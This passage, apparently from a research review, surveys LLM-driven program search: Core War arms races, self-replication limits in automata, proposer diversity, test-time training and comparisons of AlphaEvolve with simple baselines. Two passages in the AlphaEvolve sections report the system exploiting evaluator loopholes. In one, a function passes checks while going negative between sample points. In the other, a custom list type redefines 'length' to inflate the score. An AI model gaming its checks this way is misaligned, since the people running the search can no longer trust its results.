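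Evolution continued after the first replicators appeared. In the Z80 runs, the early ones copied themselves by pushing values onto the stack, an area of memory for temporary data, and several variants usually coexisted. Then replicators that used the processor's block-copy instructions took over the grid. In a two-dimensional Forth soup, slightly different replicators were still competing after 20,000 steps. Less changed in other set-ups. Very short Forth replicators in one long memory hardly evolved, and the two-byte replicators on the 8080 were never replaced by a version with a loop. The researchers call their evidence of further complexity anecdotal and leave open how much can arise. Most of the innovations they describe are better ways of copying, the only thing these worlds select for.

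### Universal computation without self-replication

A self-replicator is possible in SUBLEQ, but *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) constructs a Turing-complete world in which non-trivial self-replication is impossible.

Universality can mean two things for a cellular automaton. An automaton is *locally universal* if some bounded region of it, which may grow as the computation needs more memory, can simulate any Turing machine. It is *globally universal* if it can simulate every other automaton of the same or a lower dimension, cell by cell, through a simple local encoding. People who call a cellular automaton Turing-complete usually mean that it is locally universal.

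Their automaton is a single row of cells. Each cell contains a tape symbol, an arrow or a blank, and possibly a head, the part of a Turing machine that reads and writes. A head follows the instructions of a universal Turing machine and leaves an arrow in each cell to show which way it went. Two further rules apply:

1. Heads that become neighbours halt.
2. A head may enter a cell only if the cell has no arrow or its arrow points towards the head. Otherwise the head halts.

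A single head on a fresh tape never breaks the rule about arrows. When it leaves a cell to the right, the arrow there points right, so the arrow points towards the head when it comes back. The head can therefore carry out any computation, which makes the automaton locally universal. But the same arrow would point away from a second head approaching from the left, and that head would halt.

It follows that no head can ever reach the place where a neighbouring head started. Every head remains confined between the starting positions of its two neighbours, and no rule creates new heads. Cotler and colleagues require of a self-replicator only that it is a bounded pattern that does something over at least two time steps and produces arbitrarily many copies which do the same. On this tape nothing changes without a head, so a finite pattern with five heads can never become a hundred working copies.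 (The full proof also covers backgrounds that already contain infinitely many heads.)

This is compatible with the fact that every Turing-complete language has quines, programs that print their own source code. A head in this automaton can write a description of itself on the tape, but the description does nothing because there is no head to run it. Tierra avoids this problem because its operating system gives every daughter program a new processor.

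Self-replication is possible in any globally universal automaton, since the automaton can simulate von Neumann's machine or a one-dimensional version of it. The Game of Life is globally universal. Rule 110 is a one-dimensional automaton famous for being Turing-complete with an extremely short rule, but nobody knows whether self-replication is possible in it.

The theorem refutes the assumption that a world that allows any computation must also allow whatever else evolution needs. It does not limit program search with language models, because there the outer loop copies the candidates.

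### An arms race written by a language model

Kumar and colleagues returned to Core War, using a language model to generate mutations. Their algorithm, Digital Red Queen, starts with one warrior. In each round it evolves a new warrior to do as well as possible against all the previous winners, then adds it to them. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

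Within a round, GPT-4.1 mini receives a short Redcode manual and an existing warrior, and returns a modified version. The archive uses MAP-Elites, as in Lehman and colleagues' search for walking robots, with boxes defined by how many processes a warrior starts and how much memory it uses. At each step of a battle, the surviving warriors share a fixed reward, so a warrior gains by staying alive and eliminating others. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid of boxes with a single box, the search did markedly worse.

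Searching against a fixed opponent produced specialists. The researchers first ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96% of the human ones, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 28% on average. Warriors that the model wrote without search beat under 2% on average.

Kumar and colleagues then ran the full algorithm 96 times, each time from a different human-written warrior, and tested the winners of each round against 317 human-written warriors not used in the evolution. The winners became more general from round to round, and their behaviour became more alike. Behaviour here means a warrior's list of results against all 317 opponents, and the variance of these lists across the 96 runs fell over the rounds.

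The source code did not converge. The researchers turned each program into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model, and the variance of these lists stayed about the same. Different runs thus seem to arrive at similar behaviour through different programs, much as eyes evolved separately in mammals and insects. The embedding may pick up differences that do not matter in battle, but it also captures some relevant information, since a simple linear model could predict a warrior's generality from it moderately well ($R^2 = 0.46$).

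The convergence is weak. It appears only in statistics over many runs, and according to the fitted curves, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The language model might cause some of it, because repeated rewriting by a model can converge even without selection, but one would then expect the code to converge too. Selection for beating many different opponents seems a more likely cause. Either way, the supply of new opponents did not lead the runs to increasingly different strategies, even though Core War allows any computation that fits in its memory.

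Behaviour also changed more slowly within each run as the rounds went on. Kumar and colleagues expected some of this slowing, because one new opponent makes less difference when a warrior already has to face nine others. Dropping the older opponents would keep the task changing, but when each warrior faced only the latest winner, the runs often produced cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Keeping ten previous winners reduced the number of such cycles by 77%.

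## Which programs a language model actually proposes

After the first warrior in each run of Digital Red Queen, a language model wrote all the others, and most current program searches get their candidates in the same way. A program can enter the archive only if the model writes it. Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, express this formally. Let $X$ be the space of all code, $P_t$ the prompt in round $t$, and $S_t$ the parent programs. The next program is a random draw from the model's output distribution:

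$$x_{t+1} \sim q_{\mathcal{L}}(\cdot \mid P_t, S_t).$$

They write that the model "implicitly restricts search to a learned subset" of $X$. This subset, which they call $\mathcal{W}$, contains the programs that the model represents as plausible algorithms. Yet the search is meant to find the best program in all of $X$. If that program is not in $\mathcal{W}$, no way of choosing parents will produce it.

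Leleu and colleagues do not measure $\mathcal{W}$, and its size depends on how probable a program must be to count as a member. If any nonzero probability under some prompt is enough, $\mathcal{W}$ may include almost any program of moderate length, except those that truncated sampling excludes. If a program must be likely to appear within a realistic budget, $\mathcal{W}$ is far smaller.

### Three hundred mutations without a score

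In an ordinary search, the evaluator influences which programs the model sees, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the model. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed the evaluator. They gave a model a program, asked for a mutated version, and used whatever valid program came back as the next parent. Each chain had 300 such steps.

The programs steer an agent around a grid. They are written in a small language with three control-flow operators, three Boolean operators, four tests (such as whether there is a wall ahead), three directions and four actions. The language is typed, so a direction, for example, cannot be used where an action is required. Every loop has a maximum number of iterations, so the language is not Turing-complete.

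Gurkan and colleagues separate changes in structure from changes in detail by reducing each program to a *skeleton*. The skeleton of `IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)` is `IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)`. Replacing `TURN_LEFT` with `TURN_RIGHT` gives a new program with the same skeleton, while putting another `IF` inside the first gives a new skeleton.

The main experiment ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. For comparison, another 150 chains used classical mutation, which replaces everything below a random point in the program with random code. The classical chains visited about 143 skeletons each. The median chain from the language model visited about 10, and 87% of its chains visited fewer than 20. In those chains, more than 93% of the steps led back to a structure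 they had already visited. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs. Others stayed near one program for dozens of steps, jumped to a very different one, and got stuck again.

One instruction did as well as classical mutation. Gurkan and colleagues ran it and three others 30 times each from the same starting program:

| Source of mutations | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
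| Classical mutation (all 150 chains) | about 270 | about 143 |
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

The full results for the 50 instructions suggest that some of the convergence comes from the model following its instructions. Only 20 of the 150 chains reached 20 skeletons, and 15 of those chains came from five instructions that asked for creative, exploratory or structural changes. A model that swaps one direction for another when asked for "a small mutation" has followed the prompt. Classical mutation can replace most of a program in one step, but if it could only swap single symbols, it would never leave its first skeleton either.

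Instructions to make small changes do not explain why the chains return to identical programs. Under each of five instructions that asked for slight, minor or small changes, the chain visited exactly four programs in 300 steps from the smallest starting program. That program contains five directions and six actions, and changing only these gives $3^5 \times 4^6$, or about a million, variants, so random swaps would rarely have repeated one. The effect of wording is also hard to predict. From the same starting program, an instruction to change "the existing structure" led to 28 programs, while one that asked for "structural changes" led to 124.

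The choice of model mattered at least as much. Gurkan and colleagues tried seven models or settings with the four instructions in the table. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same skeleton. GPT-5 Mini, set to reason before answering, produced up to 301 programs (the starting program and a new one at every step) and 225 skeletons, far more than classical mutation. It also kept exploring under the instruction that made Gemini converge most. But most of the seven converged under most or all of the instructions.

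These comparisons between models use one chain for each combination of model and instruction, and a single chain can be unrepresentative. In the main experiment, the "exploratory modifications" chain from the medium-sized starting program visited 86 skeletons, whereas the 30 later chains from the same program averaged 140. All the models are also either small or from 2025. The programs are written in a toy language that hardly appears in training data, so a model may know many more ways to vary a Python program.

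Gurkan and colleagues' experiment shows that a proposer can produce a far narrower range of programs than its language allows. This range depends on the model and the prompt, so it cannot be inferred from the language. The experiment does not show that any program has a probability of zero. Because Gurkan and colleagues did not run the programs on the grid, they also cannot say whether the 143 random skeletons included more useful behaviour than the model's 10.

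A proposer with a narrower range may still find better programs. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compares a language model with a genetic algorithm in a search for quantum error-correcting codes. The genetic algorithm found codes that store more information, with a total of 1,037 on the chosen measure after 14,000 evaluations, against 704 for the language model after 213,000. But on the two grid sizes where the language model failed, the genetic algorithm's codes scored at most 4.0 on a figure of merit that also includes protection against errors. The language model's best code elsewhere scored 12.0, or 8.0 excluding codes that split into smaller ones. The test was not quite fair, because the genetic algorithm got no feedback about protection against errors, while the language model's feedback overestimated it.

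### Conversations that stay in one place

Models also repeat themselves when they talk to each other. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model converse for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or assigned roles. Each copy saw the recent messages and could retrieve older ones from a memory. The researchers ran the experiment three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

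They tracked the meaning by turning the text of each block of ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and measuring its cosine distance from the embedding of the first ten rounds. This distance is 0 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 1 for unrelated ones. It averaged only 0.192 over the last 500 rounds, although the models kept using new words throughout.

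Reddit discussions matched for topic and length moved 0.140 further from their starting points than the models' conversations did, on the same scale. They also contained a wider range of meanings at any one time, by 0.313 on a score that runs roughly from 0 to 1. On a similar score, the models' conversations narrowed by only 0.020 between the early and late rounds, so most of the gap between models and people seems to have been there from the start.

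Kong and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of remedy, mostly in shorter runs of 200 rounds, and none reliably broadened the conversations. Raising the sampling temperature (the randomness of word choice) from 0 to 2 gave Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, a vocabulary 36 times as large, but the conversation's distance from its start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Combining models from different companies did not reliably help. Training a model to be more diverse made separate runs differ more, but only because each run repeated its own nonsense. The plateau also appeared when a single model talked to itself, so it does not depend on models agreeing with each other.

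There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to program search. Models in a conversation without a topic have no task and get no outside feedback that could contradict them. In program search, an evaluator runs the code and returns a result that the model may not have expected. The outer loop can also restart from an old program with a short prompt, whereas each turn of a conversation builds on all the earlier ones.

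Gurkan and colleagues' chains are closer to these conversations than to a real search, because they too receive no outside information except error messages. In both experiments, the surface form kept changing while the structure or meaning hardly did. Whether a scored search avoids this pattern probably depends on how much information its evaluator gives the model.

### Selection and novelty filters

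Gurkan and colleagues suggest that selection might move a model out of the regions where it gets stuck. Sakarvadia and colleagues measured diversity in complete searches with scoring, using twelve versions of a simple outer loop on five tasks, with models including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On average, successive candidates still became more alike as the search went on, so selection by score is not enough to maintain variety. Independent samples from an unchanging prompt stayed more diverse.

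But some searches may not need more variety. On a task about moving data between cloud providers, the highest-scoring runs were slightly more diverse early on and then also narrowed. Refining the current design may be best when it is good, but a search that has settled on a poor design needs to try others, and the outer loop cannot easily distinguish the two cases.

The most direct remedy is to reject candidates that resemble earlier ones. ShinkaEvolve (Lange et al.) compares each new program's embedding with those of programs in the same part of the archive. If the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, another model judges whether the programs differ meaningfully.

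A filter of this kind saves evaluations but does not make a rare program easier to generate. Suppose that 93% of a model's proposals are repeats and one in 10,000 is the program we want. One in 700 of the proposals that pass the filter is then that program, but the model still has to write 10,000 proposals on average to produce it. The filter can help indirectly, since it keeps near-copies out of the archive and therefore out of later prompts.

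Sakarvadia and colleagues tested such filters too. For packing 26 circles with an open-weight OpenAI model, the average best scores over the twelve loops were:

| Filter | Best score, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| None | 2.44 ± 0.08 |
| Rejects exact copies | 2.04 ± 0.44 |
| Rejects similarity above 0.95 | 2.19 ± 0.38 |
| Rejects similarity above 0.8 | 2.34 ± 0.26 |
| Rejects above 0.95 if a judge agrees | 2.33 ± 0.23 |
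| Rejects above 0.8 if a judge agrees | 2.26 ± 0.30 |

The error margins are too wide to conclude that filters do harm, but nothing here suggests that they help. On the other four tasks, filters rarely raised the score, and then only slightly. ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and a third system designed for diversity produced more varied programs on average than the simple loops, but they did not reliably score higher.

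Better starting points did help. Sakarvadia and colleagues used part of the budget to draw independent samples, then started each of these three systems from the best sample. Final scores rose by 2% to 21% for the same total budget. When they started their own simple loops from a set of programs, requiring the set to be very varied made the results worse because it let in weaker programs.

### Mixing models and steering them

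Using several models enlarges the set of reachable programs, at least on paper. If the loop picks model A with probability $a$ and model B otherwise, a program's probability per draw is

$$a\,q_A + (1-a)\,q_B,$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are its probabilities under the two models. The mixture can therefore reach any program that either model can. With an even split, it needs at most twice as many draws from a given prompt as the better of the two would alone. ShinkaEvolve adjusts the shares during the run, giving more requests to models whose programs improve most on their parents.

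A search can benefit from a mixture of models if just one of them supplies the missing idea. Kong and colleagues' negative result for mixed conversations does not refute this, because their models had the different task of keeping a shared conversation varied. A mixture is not always necessary, though. *ThetaEvolve* reports that a single open model with 8 billion parameters matched, to within a millionth, the circle packing that ShinkaEvolve had found with six larger models.

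Leleu and colleagues steer one model instead. After each program, they ask the model which concepts the program uses and add them to a tree that runs from general ideas to specific ones. They choose parents by comparing how often each concept appears in high-scoring and low-scoring programs. On a set of open problems in combinatorics, this beat choosing parents by score alone. Most of the gain came from learning which concepts to avoid. The method seems to make better use of $\mathcal{W}$ by drawing less often from its bad parts, though its prompts can also ask for rarely used concepts.

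### Training the proposer during the search

Filters, better starting points, mixtures and steering all leave the model frozen. Reinforcement learning can instead change its weights during the search, raising the probability of outputs that score well and lowering that of the others. ThetaEvolve does this on the very problem it is trying to solve. With a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, the results for 26 circles over three runs were:

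| Proposer | Programs written per run | Average best score | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 102,400 | 2.03 | 2.13 |
| Frozen | 307,200 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| Trained during the search | 102,400 | 2.35 | 2.52 |

Training helped much more than tripling the number of samples. The 8-billion-parameter model reached about 2.636 with or without training, so there was little left to gain.

The small model apparently learned something general about improving programs. A copy saved partway through training and then frozen made faster progress on circle packing than the original model, and it also did better on problems it had not trained on. On the one problem tested, a control run that rewarded the model for little more than formatting its edits correctly did no better than leaving the original model frozen, so the benefit came from the scores.

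Another control, which trained the model on the starting program every time without an archive, did worse than a frozen model with an archive. The explanation in *ThetaEvolve* is that a model has almost no chance of writing an advanced program in one go, and training can reinforce only what the model has written. Training therefore does not replace the intermediate programs that an archive supplies. Training can also reward a model for repeating the best program it has seen, so ThetaEvolve gives a negative score to any program already in the archive.

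Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, argue that ordinary reinforcement learning has the wrong goal for discovery. It maximises the average score, but a search needs only one outstanding program. Their system, TTT-Discover, instead maximises

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

where $R$ is a program's score and a larger $\beta$ puts more emphasis on the best ones. Take three programs with scores of 0, 1.00 and 1.05, and let $\beta = 20$. Leaving aside a term that keeps the model close to its original weights, training pushes their probabilities up or down in proportion to these numbers:

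| Score | Maximising the average | TTT-Discover's objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| 1.00 | +0.32 | −0.19 |
| 1.05 | +0.37 | +1.19 |

Maximising the average rewards the two good programs almost equally. TTT-Discover's objective favours only the best one.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts of the system on a GPU kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, where a shorter running time is better. Every version wrote about 25,600 programs with the same open-weight model:

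| Training | Reuse of earlier programs | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover's objective | Yes | 1,203 |
| Maximising the average | Yes | 1,986 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| TTT-Discover's objective | No | 5,274 |
| None | No | 5,352 |

The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds. Without reuse, training made almost no difference, which agrees with the result from ThetaEvolve. With reuse, ordinary training helped only a little, while the new objective cut the time by about 40%. These figures seem to come from one run per version.

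TTT-Discover also improved the best known bound on a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876 (lower is better), for about $500 in computing. Drawing 25,600 independent samples from the frozen model gave 0.380906, which also beat the old bound. On a related inequality, TTT-Discover did slightly worse than AlphaEvolve, and for another type of kernel it did not beat the best human entry.

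An objective that favours the current best so strongly may narrow the range of programs the model proposes. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for surprise. A small separate network learns to predict how the model's internal state will change with each token. When the model picks a token other than its most likely one and the network predicts the next state badly, training usually gives that token extra credit.

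Over three runs per setting, this raised average scores on five of six mathematical problems and tied on the sixth, circle packing. The programs were also more varied, but the measure of variety compares only length, number of lines and the characters used, so longer comments would raise it too. A bonus that was too large made some results worse than no bonus.

Feng and colleagues' experiments also show how much depends on the model itself. One of the problems is to fill a 29-by-29 matrix with 1s and −1s so that its determinant is as large as possible:

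| Size of model | Frozen (best method tested) | TTT-Discover | With surprise bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.578 | 0.581 | 0.605 |
| 14 billion parameters | 0.590 | 0.586 | 0.606 |
| 235 billion parameters | not tested | 0.785 | 0.928 |

At 14 billion parameters, a good search with a frozen model beat TTT-Discover. Using a 235-billion-parameter model improved the score far more than any training method did at the smaller sizes. All of these comparisons used the same programming language and evaluator.

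Training requires a score that distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. If every attempt in a group gets the same score, training has nothing to reinforce. TTT-Discover works only with continuous scores, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave pass-or-fail problems for future work. The number of attempts also matters. TTT-Discover tries 64 programs from each parent it selects, but *PACEvolve++* (2026) points out that many evaluators are too expensive to run on more than a small group of attempts.

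## How much the search adds, and what its designers fix

A search system has a proposer, an evaluator, an outer loop and a starting program, all chosen by people. When the system breaks a record, the result may be due to the search or to the set-up people chose. Researchers have tried to separate the two by changing the set-up or simplifying the search while holding the other fixed.

### What people supply to AlphaEvolve

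AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, is a useful case because its users have published failures as well as successes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025). A person usually took up to a few hours to write the description, starting program, evaluator and any advice for a problem. AlphaEvolve then needs only thousands of samples from the language model.

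People also decide what kind of program to look for. In *search mode*, each program is a search procedure that receives the best mathematical object found so far and has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it. A single call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of objects. In *generalizer mode*, the program has to construct an object of any given size, and the evaluator averages its results over many sizes. This is harder, but the results are easier for mathematicians to understand.

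AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known result on most of the 67 problems, improved on it in several, and fell short in some. One improvement, found in generalizer mode, concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In a finite version of three-dimensional space, AlphaEvolve found Kakeya sets slightly smaller than the best known ones. Two other Google systems, Deep Think and AlphaProof, then proved a formula for the sets' size and translated the proof into the proof-checking language Lean.

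A related problem shows how much a hint can matter. It uses a grid of $q \times q$ points on which lines wrap around in a certain way. A Nikodym set is a set of points such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to find a Nikodym set that leaves out as many points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that leave out on the order of $q \log q$ points, although mathematicians already knew how to leave out about $q^{3/2}$ when $q$ is a square. For $q = 10{,}201$, ignoring constant factors, these amount to about 94,000 and one million points, respectively.

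Georgiev and colleagues then reran the experiment, telling AlphaEvolve only that a set of the smaller size was possible. It immediately found sets that leave out a constant fraction of $q^{3/2}$ points, and eventually several that match the known size. Both runs used the same programming language and evaluator, so the better programs were already expressible in the first run, but AlphaEvolve found them only with this hint.

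Advice from specialists had a similar effect. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it than when someone else did. They think it is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Their judgement applies to AlphaEvolve in 2025, and other AI systems have since proved famous open problems.

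The choice of evaluator also mattered. In a problem where the aim is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than the obvious score, the number of touching cylinders, presumably because it also rewards near misses. AlphaEvolve also exploited mistakes in evaluators. For instance, if an evaluator checks only a finite list of points to confirm that a function is positive, the search may find a function that is negative between them.

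### Revising the goal and the score

A few hours of preparation are enough partly because the developers had already learned how to state problems for AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's in-house experts put considerable effort into this over many months. One problem they worked on was to find the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere without overlapping. They learned to ask for a time-limited search that keeps improving a set of sphere positions, rather than for the positions themselves. The developers put such lessons into the prompt of a language-model assistant that drafts the starting program and evaluator for new users.

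Bäuerle and colleagues then gave the system to 11 outside mathematicians for three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each, and published several papers on what they found. They expected to revise their set-up repeatedly. A typical user started with short runs, corrected the problem statement or the evaluator, and only later began runs of several days.

One mathematician wanted to slice all the edges of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat sheets in higher dimensions) as possible. The search got stuck because the score did not measure how close a failed attempt was to working. The mathematician suggested partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed a large penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search pass through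 incomplete solutions and still favour complete ones. Partial credit of this kind matters a great deal in Silva's calculation, and here two people had to design it for this one problem.

The designers also had to close loopholes. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote a new type of list with a different meaning of "length", which raised the score without solving the problem. A second assistant checks each set-up for known loopholes before a run, but new ones still came up often. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluator, so a person has to notice the loophole, repair the evaluator and start again.

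The study comes from AlphaEvolve's own developers and has no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how much each revision contributed. The assistant also did much of the work that people used to do, and some of the mathematicians wrote no code. They still had to decide whether the draft captured the question that interested them. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to three problems, mathematicians have the same job, and they also have to interpret the constructions and prove theorems from them.

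### Search compared with plain sampling

Another way to measure what the search adds is to take most of it away. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared complete systems with two much simpler methods:

- *Independent sampling* sends the same prompt to the model again and again and keeps the best program. For the mathematical problems, this meant up to 2,000 programs.
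- *Sequential sampling* generates 20 programs, puts three of those that ran without errors into the next prompt, and repeats this for ten generations before it starts afresh. It picks the three at random, whatever their scores.

Neither method selects parents by score, and the evaluator's only other job is to pick the winner at the end. In three of the four areas they tested, the results were as follows:

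| Area | Budget | Compared with | Independent sampling at least as good | Sequential sampling at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Programming contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

In machine-learning competitions, which AIDE was designed for, independent sampling clearly lost, and both simple methods needed an extra step where the model debugs its own code. For the mathematical problems, Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a score of six out of nine doesn't show that sequential sampling is better. It does suggest that most of ShinkaEvolve's extra components add little at this budget.

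The fourth area was the design of agents, the task for which Hu and colleagues made their Turing-completeness argument. Each method had to design an agent that uses a small OpenAI model to answer questions from AIME, a school mathematics competition. ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling, and Hu and colleagues' system all produced agents that did worse on new questions than a simple hand-written one, which asks the model each question several times and takes the most common answer. The generated agents' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the questions used in the search and the new ones, compared with about five for the hand-written agents.

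Luck probably explains much of the difference. The searches tested each agent three times on 30 questions. Gideoni and colleagues' figures for one such agent imply that scores on a test of that size have a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good agents would look about five points better than it is. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising agents before choosing one, independent sampling found an agent about as good as a vote among ten answers. Better evaluation therefore helped more than a better search would have.

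A fair comparison also depends on how effort is measured. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that evolutionary search includes earlier programs in the prompt, which makes it much longer than a prompt with only the task. In 600 logged runs, evolutionary search used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per program, while independent sampling used 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gives evolutionary search about six times as many tokens.

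At equal token budgets, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method, which covered four of the five tasks. In the other three combinations, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23% to 28%. The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think this problem allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones.

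A few percent can still matter. On circle packing, a 4% lead is the difference between 2.53 and the record of about 2.64. The margins are also lower bounds, because the evolutionary searches were still improving when the comparison ended, while independent sampling had nearly stopped. Some apparent gains were false, though. On a task to schedule 300 database transactions, one search seemed to do five times as well as independent sampling, but its best program scheduled only three of them. Excluding such programs, the lead was 2%.

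### Keeping only the best program

Gideoni and colleagues' simple methods ignore the scores during the search. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) argue in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* that a search needs only a little more than that. Hill Sampling has no archive. It samples a batch of edits to the current program, typically 512, from a frozen model and keeps the best one if it scores at least as well as the current program.

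Hill Sampling scored 2.6359830849 on packing 26 circles after 14 batches, which took under five hours on eight graphics processors. This beat the best previously published result, ThetaEvolve's, by less than a hundred-millionth. It also beat AlphaEvolve on an Erdős problem about overlapping functions (0.38090 against 0.38092, where lower is better), but not TTT-Discover. Beck and colleagues then tried adding features to Hill Sampling on the Erdős problem, such as an archive of good programs, a preference for diverse programs, separate subpopulations and feedback from running the code. None improved the results significantly, and most made them worse.

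Beck and colleagues object that Gideoni and colleagues' methods never consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any area, and that they do worse than Hill Sampling on the three problems it was tested on. The first objection is fair. The second holds for circle packing and the Erdős problem, but not for the third problem, which is about sums and differences of sets of integers. Hill Sampling scored 1.110 there, below the 1.124 and 1.118 that Gideoni and colleagues had reached with independent and sequential sampling. The two groups used different models and budgets, so these scores are weak evidence about which method is better.

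They also disagree about how much human advice matters. In Gideoni and colleagues' tests, ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse. Hill Sampling reached the same best score on circle packing without hints or a starting program, but it did much worse on the Erdős problem without the starting program.

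On the sets problem, the starting program seems to have held the search back. It looks only at integers below 250, whereas the best known sets are sparse and contain numbers that may be in the millions. All the methods that Beck and colleagues tried got stuck at about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score, and hundreds of thousands of edits did not lead the search away from the poor starting idea. In a separate run, they removed the starting program and told the model what the known sets look like, which raised the result to 99%. They also changed the model and allowed more running time, so the hint may not explain all of the improvement.

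A larger comparison suggests that no one recipe is best. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested 30 versions of the outer loop on 12 combinations of model and mathematical problem, using over 3.1 million samples. Their baseline edits only the best program so far, as Hill Sampling does. Occasionally going back to an older program helped with some combinations and hurt with others. The full OpenEvolve recipe generally did worse than simpler versions. A more reliable approach was to start several kinds of search, stop the ones that began badly and give their budget to the rest.

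Results also depend on how one divides the budget. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution or Illusion?* that, on one task, the strategy that ranked last of three with a single run each ranked first with forty runs each. Most published comparisons use only a few runs, so their rankings may change with more.

### Changing the problem instead of the search

Several methods in Gideoni and colleagues' experiments reached exactly the same score, which suggests that the problem itself limited how high they could score. The researchers tested this on the *uncertainty inequality*, which involves a function and its Fourier transform (a description of the function as a mixture of waves). Under certain conditions, the two cannot both stop being negative very close to zero. Mathematicians want to find the smallest possible distance from zero, and any function that meets the conditions gives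 an upper bound on it.

The usual approach, which AlphaEvolve also took, builds the function from the first four terms of a particular series, and the search only has to choose three numbers. The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed the first eight terms and rescaled the series to avoid numerical errors. All three methods they ran reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Changing the problem this way lowered the bound about twenty times as much as the search had.

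They also made three other problems more restrictive:

| Problem | Usual rules | Best bound | Restricted rules | Best bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | Any radius | 2.636 | Radius at most 0.1 | 2.514 |
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | Any number of steps | 0.3809 | Ten steps | 0.3824 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | Any number of steps | 0.896 | Ten steps | 0.868 |

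Under the restricted rules, simple and complex methods did equally well or nearly so, which is not surprising because a low enough limit on the possible score will stop every method. On the autocorrelation problem, the choice of method mattered more once that limit was raised. Allowing any number of steps raised ShinkaEvolve's score by 0.028, but the simple methods' scores by only 0.007 and 0.013. A wider search space makes better results possible, but a method may still not find them. On the kissing number in eleven dimensions, no method given $20 came near AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres. The simple methods both reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402.

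Gideoni and colleagues use "search space" here for the set of mathematical objects that the evaluator accepts. In the uncertainty problem, programs were written in Python both before and after the change, so the set of possible programs stayed the same size. But the evaluator originally accepted only three numbers. A program could use any computation to choose them, but it couldn't submit a function with eight terms. The evaluator can therefore exclude the best answers even when the programs are written in a Turing-complete language.

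This is why they call current systems a "confined open-ended search". They refer to the Turing-completeness arguments by Hu, Xiong, Zhang and their colleagues, and ask how open-ended a system can be if it leaves the most important parts of the problem unchanged. In most systems, people write the evaluator, the form of the answer and the advice in the prompt before the run, and the search varies only the program.

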